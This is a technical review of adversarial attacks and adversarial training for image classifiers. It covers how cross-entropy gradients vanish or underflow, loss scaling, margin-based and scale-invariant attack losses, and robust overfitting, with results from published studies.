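In *CE-based white-box adversarial attacks will not work using super-fitting*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) propose deliberately causing underflow as a defence. They trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 images with ordinary cross-entropy for up to 30,000 epochs. The logits of the wrong classes became so negative that their exponentials could round to zero. A small convolutional network had 88.97% accuracy on clean images and 83.72% against 20-step PGD on cross-entropy. A ResNet-18 had 83.85% on clean images and 68.75% against the same attack.

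To reach this state faster, they add the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit to the training loss. This term is the negative of the margin, so its derivative with respect to the margin is always −1. Unlike the derivative of cross-entropy, it doesn't shrink after the network fits the data, so training keeps pushing the logits apart. In their comparison, training with this term alone took 500 iterations instead of 30,000 for the small network, and 3,000 for the ResNet-18.

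Super-fitting resists attacks through gradient masking. Yang and colleagues claim that it resists all present and future white-box attacks based on cross-entropy. (A white-box attack has full access to the network.) Multiplying any network's logits by a large enough constant would also stop a cross-entropy attack, but every adversarial example would remain. An attacker with full access could divide the logits by a constant or follow the gradients of the logits directly. The training loss does not require the decision boundary to move away from the images.

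Their results contain signs of masking. In one test, neither FGSM nor a 20-step attack changed either network's accuracy from its clean accuracy. In another, the ResNet-18 had 84.21% accuracy under attack but 82.65% on clean images. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because the unchanged image is always within the attack's budget.

A better starting point also made the defence look weaker. Yang and colleagues tested an attack called A³, which first follows the gradient of a random combination of logits. Accuracy was 78.59% on CIFAR-10 and 41.71% on CIFAR-100, compared with 86.56% and 55.19% against 100-step PGD. A³ normally uses a margin-based loss for the rest of its search, but they replaced that loss with cross-entropy. Their experiments therefore don't measure robustness to attacks that never use cross-entropy.

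Their long training runs are still relevant to the slowdown that Deng and colleagues expect, because the logits grew this far apart under ordinary cross-entropy, without the extra term. But the networks trained only on clean images, and adversarial training may not produce such large margins.

### 16-bit training and loss scaling

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so 16-bit arithmetic is attractive. In *Mixed Precision Training*, Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017) store weights, activations and gradients in 16 bits, which nearly halves memory use. They keep a 32-bit copy of the weights for the updates and use loss scaling to preserve small gradients.

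Loss scaling multiplies the loss by a large constant S before the backward pass. Every gradient then grows by the same factor, which can lift it above the underflow threshold. In an example from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), all the first-layer weight gradients were zero without scaling, but only 35.9% were zero with S = 65,536. The software divides the gradients by S before it updates the weights. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) describes a dynamic version, which raises S gradually and lowers it as soon as a gradient overflows (becomes too large for the format).

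Loss scaling protects input gradients as well as weight gradients, because both are computed by a backward pass from the loss. Suppose the loss coefficient is 0.000045, as at a margin of 10, and backpropagation multiplies it by 0.0001. The result, 4.5 × 10⁻⁹, rounds to zero in the standard 16-bit format, but scaling the loss by S = 65,536 raises it to about 0.0003, which the format can represent. The attack must apply the scaling in its own backward pass, because scaling used only for the weight update doesn't affect the attack's gradients. If the attack steps along the raw gradient, it must then divide the gradient by S, preferably in 32 bits so that the result doesn't underflow again. Steps that use only the gradient's sign don't need this division.

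Loss scaling can't restore a coefficient that has already become zero. If the software computes the softmax in 32 bits and then converts the coefficients to 16 bits, scaling the loss by S = 65,536 keeps the other class's coefficient from underflowing until the margin reaches about 28, instead of 17. But the true class's coefficient still rounds to zero at 17, so between 17 and 28 loss scaling preserves only the distorted gradient.

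A batch can also contain images with very different margins. Dynamic scaling lowers S when the largest gradients overflow, even if the most confidently classified images need a larger S. In the standard 16-bit format, the largest positive number is about 10¹² times the smallest, so no single S can preserve the coefficients of images whose margins differ by more than about 28.

Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, tested a closely related effect by attacking four pretrained networks with 10,000 ImageNet-style photographs, in batches of 1 to 128 images. Attacks were weaker in 16-bit than in 32-bit arithmetic at every batch size. Larger batches also weakened the attacks when the code averaged the loss over the batch. The largest drop was for ℓ2 PGD on InceptionV3, where the success rate fell from 94.54% for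 single images to 85.47% for batches of 128.

Summing the losses instead of averaging them removed this drop. For a batch of 128, this is the same as loss scaling with S = 128. With summed losses, 16-bit attacks on large batches were often stronger than 32-bit attacks with averaged losses.

Redgrave and Crum attribute the drop to vanishing gradients, but underflow may not fully explain it. Dividing the loss by 128 lowers the margin at which the gradient underflows by only about 4.9. A small constant in the denominator of the normalized step could also weaken the attack, which would help explain why ℓ2 attacks were weakened more than sign-based ℓ∞ attacks.

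They warn that summing the losses is harder to adopt in adversarial training, because it can require changing the learning rate and other settings. Standard adversarial training can avoid this by summing the losses for the attack and averaging them for the weight update, since the two use separate backward passes. Shafahi and colleagues' method uses one backward pass for both, so it would have to rescale one of the gradients afterwards.

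Adversarial training in 16-bit arithmetic doesn't necessarily lead to severe masking. Wong and colleagues proposed half precision for fast adversarial training, and Croce and Hein evaluated a CIFAR-10 network from that work. Its accuracy was 45.93% against PGD on cross-entropy and 45.94% against PGD on the difference between logits, so cross-entropy was no less effective there. This test was on the finished network, so finite precision could still have weakened some attacks during training.

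## Loss functions that keep the gradient usable

Sign steps and loss scaling both depend on the cross-entropy derivative, so neither can recover a coefficient that has already rounded to zero. An attack can avoid the problem by maximizing a different function of the logits. Any perturbation within the budget that changes the prediction is an adversarial example, whichever loss the search used.

With two classes, the choice of loss affects only the speed of the search. Cross-entropy then depends only on the margin, so it has the same worst perturbation as any other loss that rises as the margin falls. With more classes, different losses can have different worst perturbations.

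### Five attack losses on the same logits

Suppose a network outputs the logits (12, 2, 0) and the first class is the correct one, so the margin is 10. The table gives the values of five attack losses and their derivatives with respect to each logit. Backpropagation computes the input gradient of a loss by multiplying each logit's input gradient by the matching derivative in the table and adding up the results.

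| Attack loss | Value | True class | Runner-up | Third class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 0.000052 | −0.000052 | 0.000045 | 0.000006 |
| Margin loss | −10 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| DLR | −0.83 | −0.014 | 0.083 | −0.069 |
| Cross-entropy aimed at the runner-up | −10.00005 | −0.99995 | 0.99995 | −0.000006 |
| Cross-entropy on logits divided by 10 | 0.51 | −0.040 | 0.022 | 0.018 |

The margin loss, also called the Carlini-Wagner loss, is the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit. Its derivatives with respect to those two logits are always 1 and −1, so they don't shrink as the model becomes more confident, and the loss contains no exponential that could underflow. In the earlier two-class model with J = 1, a search with raw gradient steps takes 10 units of time to get from a margin of 10 to the decision boundary with the margin loss, and 22,000 with cross-entropy.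 Switching to the margin loss therefore removes the slowdown that Deng and colleagues expect, even without scale-free steps.

The margin loss depends only on the logits of the true class and the runner-up, so no other class affects its gradient, even one whose decision boundary is closer in input space. The gradient also changes abruptly whenever another class becomes the runner-up. The loss still scales with the logits, so extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too, as Croce and Hein point out.

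They designed the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) to remove this dependence on scale. Writing z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the largest and third-largest logits, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes the numerator and the denominator equally, so the loss and its input gradient stay the same. DLR requires at least three classes and ignores all but the top three logits when the image is correctly classified. The attack can also raise the loss by increasing the denominator, without getting closer to an adversarial example. If the third logit in the example falls from 0 to −8, DLR rises from −0.83 to −0.5, but the margin is still 10.

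A targeted attack tries to produce one particular wrong class. Plain DLR doesn't work for this when the target class has the third-largest logit, because the ratio is then −1 for every such image. Croce and Hein therefore replace z₍₃₎ in the targeted version with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits.

A targeted attack can also use cross-entropy. The attack computes the loss as if the runner-up were the correct label, then minimizes it. (The table shows the negative of this loss, so a larger value is always better for the attack.) The derivatives are almost the same as for the margin loss until the runner-up's score catches up with the true class's. With two classes, the negated loss is exactly the replacement loss in Mianjy and Arora's guarantee. But the attack guesses its target at the start of the search, and another class may be easier to reach.

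Dividing the logits by a constant T before the softmax keeps every class in the gradient, but it makes the wrong classes harder to tell apart. In the example, the third class originally has 14% of the runner-up's weight, which rises to 82% at T = 10 and 98% at T = 100. No single T suits every image. At T = 10, a margin of 1,100 becomes 110, and e^−110 still underflows in 32-bit arithmetic.

Croce and Hein compared three of these losses on 43 networks that other researchers had trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Under the version of fixed-step PGD that was most often the strongest, the networks' average accuracy was 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. The choice of loss made little difference for ℓ2 attacks.

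The gap in accuracy between cross-entropy and targeted DLR attacks varies greatly between networks. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 44.75% under cross-entropy and 44.28% under targeted DLR. On a defence by Zhang and Xu, it was 71.40% under cross-entropy and 37.54% under targeted DLR. Part of these differences comes from extra attempts, because the targeted attack tried nine classes while the cross-entropy attack ran once.

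### Near-zero loss in conventionally trained networks

Carlini and Wagner found near-zero loss in defensive distillation, a defence whose training produced very large logit margins. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan looked for the same problem in networks with no special defence. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularization, attacked it with FGSM at a budget of 8/255, and compared the images where the attack succeeded with those where it failed.

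| Average over images | Attack succeeded | Attack failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | 0.0643 | 0.0011 |
| Length of the input gradient | 2.07 | 0.034 |
| Margin | 7.20 | 18.73 |

The typical image in the second group had a loss far below the average of 0.0011. A margin of 18.73 corresponds to a loss of about 10⁻⁸, so a few less confident images must account for most of that average. Many of the images that survived the attack had losses below 10⁻⁸.

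An attack that used another network's gradients gave further evidence of gradient masking. Lee and Chandrakasan made FGSM perturbations on a second network with the same architecture, trained with weight decay, and applied them to the first. The first network's accuracy fell to 13.22%, compared with 14.04% when the attack used its own gradients. Without masking, the attack using the network's own gradients should be at least as strong. For one image with zero loss, following the first network's gradient didn't raise the loss even with a perturbation of 16/255, but following the second network's gradient raised it easily.

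They tried to compensate in two ways, by dividing the logits by a constant and by targeting a wrong class. The table shows the small network's accuracy in percent.

| Attack loss | FGSM, ε = 4/255 | PGD, ε = 4/255 | PGD, ℓ2, ε = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 19.50 | 2.55 | 3.82 |
| Logits divided by 10 | 13.77 | 2.06 | 0.11 |
| Logits divided by 100 | 15.38 | 2.26 | 0.28 |
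| Random wrong class | 14.59 | 2.03 | 0.25 |
| Least likely class | 17.62 | 2.67 | 1.39 |
| Runner-up class | 10.79 | 1.68 | 0.03 |

The runner-up class was the best target in all three tests. The least likely class was a poor target, probably because its boundary is usually far away. Dividing by 100 worked less well than dividing by 10, which is consistent with the loss of contrast between wrong classes.

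Lee and Chandrakasan then applied the runner-up version to eight networks, using it only on the images where the ordinary attack had failed. Each pair of numbers gives the accuracy in percent before and after this second attack, at a budget of 4/255. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Dataset and network | Clean | FGSM | FGSM, random start | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
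| CIFAR-10, small | 84.75 | 19.50 → 10.79 | 29.81 → 29.11 | 2.55 → 1.68 |
| CIFAR-10, small with batch normalization | 87.09 | 28.66 → 9.93 | 28.39 → 19.03 | 6.26 → 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual | 91.65 | 21.90 → 11.34 | 20.79 → 13.46 | 0.02 → 0 |
| SVHN, small with batch normalization | 94.29 | 28.60 → 23.81 | 43.36 → 42.21 | 2.80 → 2.59 |
| SVHN, wide residual | 95.42 | 49.74 → 45.46 | 58.22 → 57.04 | 4.06 → 3.73 |
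| TinyImageNet, VGG | 50.32 | 11.32 → 7.44 | 20.16 → 16.56 | 7.94 → 4.10 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG with batch normalization | 50.72 | 4.16 → 3.22 | 11.68 → 10.70 | 0.64 → 0.48 |
| TinyImageNet, wide residual | 57.24 | 19.78 → 3.36 | 23.40 → 9.86 | 2.02 → 0.40 |

In the second row, almost all the apparent robustness to PGD disappears. Ordinary attacks with a random start got as many attempts as the compensated ones. Plain FGSM has no random start, so repeating it would change nothing. Its compensated version therefore had one more attempt, which may explain some of the larger drops in that column.

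Weight decay reduced the drop on the small network, but making the network four times wider or adding batch normalization increased the FGSM drop to about 19 points. The PGD drop grew to 4.51 points with the wider network and 6.16 points with batch normalization.

Vanishing input gradients can distort comparisons of robustness between networks. A network 16 times as wide as the smallest appeared 10.14 points more robust to ℓ2 PGD, but the advantage shrank to 0.41 points after Lee and Chandrakasan corrected for near-zero loss and for the kinks in the network.

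All eight networks in the table were trained conventionally, so these numbers don't measure the effect in adversarial training. Lee and Chandrakasan tested one adversarially trained network, with all their corrections applied together. Its accuracy against PGD fell only from 65.58% to 64.82%. They attacked test images with a budget of 4/255, half the budget used in training. Late in training, margins on training images can be much larger.

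Something besides near-zero loss also slowed the attacks. Even after the corrections, a network trained with steadily increasing weight decay kept 7.11% accuracy against five PGD steps, compared with 0.12% for a network trained without weight decay. After 100 steps, both were below 0.1%. Starting the search along a direction of high curvature instead of a random one lowered the 7.11% to 4.82% with the same number of backward passes.

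### Dividing by the gap between the top two logits

Yu and Xu replace the fixed divisor with one that fits each image, in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (2023). Their loss, MIFPE, divides the logits by the gap Δ between the two largest and then applies cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{MIFPE}}(z,y)=L_{\text{CE}}\!\left(\frac{t\,z}{\Delta},\,y\right),\qquad t=1$$

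The code treats Δ as a constant during backpropagation, so Δ rescales the logits but adds no gradient of its own. Dividing by Δ makes the top two logits differ by exactly 1. In the example, Δ is 10, so MIFPE gives the same derivatives as dividing by 10. For an image with a margin of 1,100, MIFPE would divide by 1,100, and the gradient wouldn't underflow.

Yu and Xu chose t = 1 by experiment. Yu and colleagues derive t from theory in a version called T-MIFPE. Their error bound shrinks as the most important gradient term grows, so they choose t to make that term large. The best t depends on whether the attack is targeted and whether it has already succeeded. In the table, c = t/Δ, and p₁ is the rescaled softmax probability of the class with the largest logit.

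| Situation | Quantity to make large | Choice of t |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untargeted, not yet successful | c(1 − p₁) | The value that maximizes it |
| Untargeted, successful | c p₁ | As large as underflow allows |
| Targeted, not yet successful | c(p₁ − p_target) | As large as underflow allows |
| Targeted, successful | c(1 − p₁) | The value that maximizes it |

With two classes, the first quantity is proportional to t/(1 + exp(t)), which peaks near t = 1.28, as in the earlier scaling argument. For the logits (12, 2, 0), the best t is about 1.34 and increases the gradient term by only 6% over t = 1. If nine wrong classes were tied, the best t would be about 2.1 and the increase would be 43%. The formula gives t only implicitly because its sums also depend on t.

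In the two situations where underflow sets the limit, the quantity grows steadily with t. Yu and colleagues therefore use

$$t^*=\max\left\{1,\;\frac{\lambda\,(z_{(1)}-z_{(2)})}{z_{(1)}-z_j}\right\}$$

where j is the true class in an untargeted attack and the target in a targeted one. The constant λ is the underflow threshold, about 103 in 32-bit arithmetic. In the earlier cat example, a successful attack produced the logits (1, 2, 0), so t* is 103. The rescaled softmax then puts practically all the probability on "dog", and the gradient becomes a multiple of the margin loss's gradient. The attack recomputes t* before every step because the logits change and an image can move from one situation to another.

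Yu and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks. They ran 100 PGD steps with momentum on networks that other groups had trained for robustness, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on MNIST and about 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets. The table shows a selection of the results, given as accuracy in percent. TRADES is a form of adversarial training whose attack maximizes the difference between the clean and perturbed predictions. The AutoAttack figures come from a much longer search of at least 4,900 steps.

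| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, TRADES | 93.69 | 93.88 | 94.49 | 93.63 | 93.62 | 92.71 |
| MNIST, fast adversarial training | 86.82 | 86.96 | 87.42 | 86.60 | 86.59 | 82.93 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.27 | 53.27 | 53.08 |
| CIFAR-10, fast adversarial training | 45.75 | 45.81 | 46.89 | 43.57 | 43.57 | 43.21 |
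| CIFAR-10, Atzmon and colleagues | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.15 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial weight perturbation | 33.09 | 30.74 | 31.13 | 29.32 | 29.28 | 28.86 |
| CIFAR-100, progressive hardening | 26.18 | 26.69 | 27.26 | 25.24 | 25.16 | 24.57 |

The theoretical choice of t adds very little to the attack's strength. T-MIFPE was never more than 0.2 points stronger than MIFPE on the MNIST and CIFAR networks. On two of the three CIFAR-100 networks, it was slightly weaker than GAMA-PGD, an earlier attack with the same number of steps.

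MIFPE's improvement over cross-entropy is larger, but rounding is probably not the main reason on most of these networks. The margin loss contains no exponentials, so it should also fix any rounding problem in the softmax. It did so on the defence by Atzmon and colleagues, where it lowered accuracy by 39 points. But on the CIFAR-10 network from fast adversarial training, the margin loss did no better than cross-entropy, while MIFPE lowered accuracy by about two points. MIFPE keeps all the classes in the gradient and gives the lower-ranked ones more weight when margins are large, which may make its search direction more useful.

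T-MIFPE lowered the measured accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks by 0.6 to 3.2 points at that budget, excluding the defence by Atzmon and colleagues. So cross-entropy attacks with sign steps missed few adversarial examples on test images for these fully trained networks.

### An attack that doesn't depend on scale

FAB, the boundary attack by Croce and Hein, replaces the loss with geometry. At the current point it approximates the logits by linear functions and estimates the distance to each wrong class's decision boundary. For wrong class l and an ℓ2 budget, the estimate is

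$$d_l=\frac{|z_l-z_y|}{\|\nabla_x z_l-\nabla_x z_y\|_2}$$

This distance doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein prove that rescaling the logits, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change the attack's output.

The nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring class. In the example, the true class leads the second class by 10 and the third by 12. If those two differences have input gradients of length 1 and 2, the estimated distances are 10 and 6, so FAB moves towards the third class, whereas an attack using the margin loss would move towards the second.

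FAB has no step size to tune. It projects both the current point and the original image onto the estimated boundary, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections. Using the original image keeps the perturbation small, and a slight overshoot helps the search cross the boundary. Once the network misclassifies the point, FAB moves it 10% of the way back towards the original image and continues searching, so it finds smaller and smaller perturbations.

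Pang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was trained without adversarial training. PGD on cross-entropy, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, left its accuracy at 90.2%. Dividing the logits by a million reduced its accuracy to 12.9% or 2.5%, depending on the step size. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without rescaling.

Scale invariance doesn't help FAB if the logits' own gradients are misleading. When Croce and Hein tested a defence by Xiao and colleagues, FAB left the network's accuracy at 79.28%, while an attack that doesn't use gradients reduced it to 20.44%.

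FAB is also awkward to use for the attack search in adversarial training. It searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, whereas the min-max objective calls for the perturbation with the highest loss. The standard version computes the input gradient of every logit, which takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. A targeted version avoids this by considering only one wrong class at a time, starting with the runner-up.

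### A separate loss for the attack during training

Adversarial training can use one loss for the attack and another for the weight update, because the perturbation stays constant during the update. But Danskin's theorem, which Mądry and colleagues use to justify the update, requires the attack to maximize the same loss that training minimizes. With more than two classes, an attack that uses a margin loss may stop at a perturbation that doesn't maximize cross-entropy.

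Robey, Latorre and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) that the attack should still use a different objective. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error, up to a constant factor, and a perturbation can raise an upper bound without causing an error. Suppose one perturbation gives the true class a probability of 0.11 and spreads the rest equally over nine other classes. The prediction is still correct, but the cross-entropy is 2.21. Another perturbation gives the true class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, so the network misclassifies the image, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy perfectly would choose the first perturbation and miss the adversarial example.

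*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a formulation in which the attack maximizes a continuous, margin-based version of the classification error, while training minimizes an upper bound on the error. It describes this separation as necessary for the solution to keep its guarantees for classification error. This argument concerns what the attack should look for, and it applies even when the gradient is large. The margin would also keep the loss derivative from vanishing.

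TRADES separates the two losses differently. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, train on clean images with cross-entropy and add a penalty if a perturbation can change the network's predicted probabilities:

$$L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\delta}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here f gives the softmax probabilities, and D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Teymourian and colleagues use β = 6 and a ten-step search on CIFAR-10. The search moves along the sign of the divergence's gradient, according to *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023).

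The divergence doesn't prevent the gradient from vanishing. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero at the clean image, so its gradient there is zero whatever the margin, and the search needs a random start. Even after a random start, the gradient stays tiny near a confident prediction. If a perturbation changes the logits from (12, 2, 0) to (11, 3, 0), the derivative with respect to the true class's logit is −0.00030 for the divergence and −0.00035 for cross-entropy.

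TRADES trains robust networks. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, its CIFAR-10 network kept 53.08% accuracy against AutoAttack, compared with 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Its accuracy on clean images was slightly lower, at 84.92% against 87.14%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attack's loss, because TRADES also changes the loss used to update the weights. Rice and colleagues reached 53.42% against AutoAttack with standard adversarial training, though their network had a wider architecture.

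Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, separated the effects of the attack loss and the training loss by testing different combinations of the two. TRADES gave higher robust accuracy than standard adversarial training with most attack losses, so its advantage came at least partly from the loss used to update the weights. For TRADES, attacking with cross-entropy gave the highest robust accuracy when there was less training data, and attacking with the KL divergence gave the highest when there was more.

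Gowal and colleagues found that using the margin loss for the attack during training produced noticeable gradient masking, a problem that doesn't arise in evaluation. The network may be adapting to the fact that the loss considers only the highest-scoring wrong class at each step. Training could then reduce the adversarial loss by making that class a misleading target, even though a perturbation could still push the input into another wrong class.

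## Whether attacks weaken late in real training, and how training can be changed

An attack search may raise the loss less and less as training goes on because the loss derivative is vanishing. Adversarial examples then still exist within the perturbation budget, but the input gradient is tiny or, in finite precision, wrong. Another possible cause is a curved loss surface, where the gradient can be large but doesn't point towards the worst perturbation. Training may also have made the network robust on that image, so that no perturbation within the budget changes its prediction and there is no adversarial example to find.

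### Telling the causes apart

Altering the attack can show which cause is responsible. The test requires the network's weights from several points in training and a set of training images on which the training attack fails. The table lists the expected result of three altered attacks on those images.

| Cause | Same number of steps, gradient rescaled | Many small steps and restarts, gradient rescaled | Same long attack, larger budget |
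| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vanishing loss derivative | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Curved loss surface | Mostly fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Empty budget | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

Rescaling removes the effect of a small loss derivative on raw gradient steps. A small derivative affects sign steps only through rounding and underflow, and 64-bit arithmetic avoids both up to a margin of about 37.

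All three causes can occur in one network on different images, so the test should count the images affected by each cause rather than compare average losses. If the long attack fails on an image, there is probably no adversarial example within the budget, but the failure doesn't prove it.

### Robust overfitting and the training loss

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that after a certain point in adversarial training, further training keeps lowering the adversarial loss on training data but raises it on test data. They call this robust overfitting.

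The main example is a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD with sign steps. Its error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% shortly after epoch 100, when the learning rate dropped tenfold, and then rose to 51.4%. Over the same period, its error on clean test images fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%.

The table shows, in percent, the lowest error on attacked test images during training and the average error over the last five epochs. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255, except on ImageNet, where it was 4/255.

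| Dataset | ℓ∞, lowest | ℓ∞, final | ℓ2, lowest | ℓ2, final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 39.0 | 45.6 | 25.2 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 28.4 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 56.8 | 62.5 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 | 63.0 | 94.8 |

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training images to decide when to stop, and their ResNet-18 had an error of 46.9% on attacked test images. Training to the end with the best weight decay setting gave an error of 55.2%. With early stopping, standard PGD training also matched TRADES, with an error of 42.3% compared with the 43.4% reported in the TRADES paper.

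Rice and colleagues argue that robust overfitting comes from poor generalization rather than from a weak attack. Catastrophic overfitting shows up when a stronger attack is run on the training images, whereas robust overfitting appears only on test images, and under the same attack used in training. FGSM training with a step of 7/255 avoided catastrophic overfitting but still showed robust overfitting.

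This argument doesn't rule out a weakening attack as a contributing cause. A weak attack can't raise the measured test error directly, because it would find fewer errors on test images too. But it could supply poor training examples, and the network could then lose robustness it had gained earlier.

Error rates also don't determine how close the training loss is to zero, because a correctly classified image can still have a loss above 2.

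Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 10/255 and sorted the attacked training images by loss. At large budgets, where robust overfitting occurred, many images had small losses and many others had large ones. At small budgets, most images had small losses, but robustness on test images didn't fall. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) likewise reports that robust overfitting was less pronounced at 2/255 than at larger budgets.

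A low adversarial loss isn't harmful in itself. At a budget of 2/255, the most likely reason for it is that most training images have no adversarial examples within that budget.

A "small" loss in these studies can also be far too large to stall a search. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) counts training images with losses between 0 and 0.5, and at 0.5 the loss derivative 1 − p_y is still 0.39. Raw gradient steps slow severely only at much lower losses, such as 0.000045, the loss of a two-class image with a margin of 10.

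### A widening gap between short and long attacks

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Overfitting or Underfitting?*, attribute the loss of robustness to a weakened attack, which they call perturbation underfitting. Weight updates can lower the adversarial loss either by making the network robust or by making the attack fail. Standard training does nothing to prevent the second, because no update strengthens the attack.

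They measured an attack's weakness by how much more a longer attack raised the loss of the same network. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five-step PGD, the gap in loss between five-step and twenty-step PGD grew throughout training. In FGSM training, the gap between FGSM and ten-step PGD was small at first, then jumped at epoch 21, when accuracy against twenty-step PGD fell from 44.36% to 0%.

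Li, Liu and colleagues tested the FGSM perturbations on a separate network trained with ten-step PGD. The perturbations became more damaging early in training, but at epoch 21 their effect dropped to the level of random noise.

The widening gap is evidence that an empty budget isn't the only cause, because the longer attack found perturbations with a higher loss inside the same budget. It doesn't distinguish a vanishing loss derivative from a curved surface. Li, Liu and colleagues give a formula for PGD that uses the raw gradient, but they also describe PGD as an iterative version of FGSM, which suggests they used sign steps. If so, a small derivative would affect the attack only through rounding and underflow.

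A loss gap can also widen when the attacks haven't changed. Suppose a five-step attack brings a two-class image to a margin of −1 and a twenty-step attack brings it to −1.5. Their losses are 1.31 and 1.70, a gap of 0.39. If the network doubles all its logits, the same two perturbations have losses of 2.13 and 3.05, and the gap grows to 0.92. Both perturbations fool the network before and after the doubling. Part of the growth in the measured gap could therefore reflect larger logits.

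### Curvature under FGSM and PGD training

Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, compared the two kinds of training on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network. After 4,000 iterations of FGSM training, FGSM and PGD raised the average loss by similar amounts. After 60,000 iterations, PGD raised it far more than FGSM did at a budget of 8/255. Plots of the loss around training images showed sharp curvature at the end of training but not early on. This supports the view that a curved loss surface weakens the FGSM attack late in FGSM training.

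In PGD training, the gap between FGSM and PGD was small at both times, and the plots showed no sharp curvature. The average loss also rose steadily as the FGSM perturbation grew, whereas in the FGSM-trained network a longer step could produce a lower loss.

These results could still be consistent with the widening gap in five-step PGD training, because a gap can grow steadily and still be small compared with the one in FGSM training. The two studies also compared different pairs of attacks, and Vivek and Babu plotted the losses at only two points in training.

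A small gap between FGSM and PGD suggests that the search is easy, but a vanishing loss derivative can also produce one. Both attacks use the gradient of cross-entropy, so if that gradient underflows to zero on an image, both fail and the gap is zero. Comparing attacks that use cross-entropy with attacks that use a margin-based loss would reveal this failure.

### Gradient size, curvature and attack strength together

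The most direct measurements come from Li and Spratling (2022), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*. They tracked the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, the curvature of the loss and the strength of the training attack over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. For curvature, they added up the absolute values of the 20 largest eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives. They defined the attack's effectiveness as

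$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L(x+\delta)-L(x)}{L(x+\delta^*)-L(x)}\right]$$

where δ is the training attack's perturbation and δ* comes from 50-step PGD. An effectiveness of 1 means that the training attack raises the loss as much as the long one.

Attacks became less effective throughout training while curvature rose, even in runs without catastrophic overfitting. The gradient norms on training and validation images also diverged after the first drop in the learning rate. The model's growing confidence would produce this split, because it shrinks the gradient only on correctly classified images.

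Li and Spratling then tested whether weak attacks cause curvature. They generated strong perturbations with 20-step PGD and weakened them, either by shrinking them or by flipping the signs of some entries. After a robust network was trained on the weakened perturbations for one epoch, its loss surface was more curved, and weaker perturbations produced more curvature. FGSM and ten-step PGD were less effective on networks with more curved loss surfaces, and FGSM's effectiveness fell more. Adding random noise to a network's weights gave the same relation between curvature and attack effectiveness.

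Together these tests suggest a feedback loop in which weak perturbations let the surface curve, and the curvature weakens the next perturbations. Curvature is therefore the best-supported cause of the weakening in this study.

Confidence may still account for part of the fall in effectiveness, because the ratio depends on the logits' scale. Suppose an image has a clean margin of 5, the training attack lowers it to 2 and the long attack lowers it to 1. The effectiveness is 0.39, but if all the logits double, it falls to 0.14 with the same perturbations. A ratio of margin reductions would be 0.75 in both cases.

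The table shows the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient and the curvature for a ResNet-18 on test images at the end of training.

| Training | Gradient norm | Curvature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 276.0 | 17.22 |
| FGSM | 48.00 | 0.230 |
| Ten-step PGD | 30.90 | 0.117 |

After PGD training, the input gradient was far from zero on the average test image. To first order, moving every pixel by 8/255 in the gradient's direction would raise the loss by about 0.97. But the attack search during training uses training images, which can have much smaller gradients.

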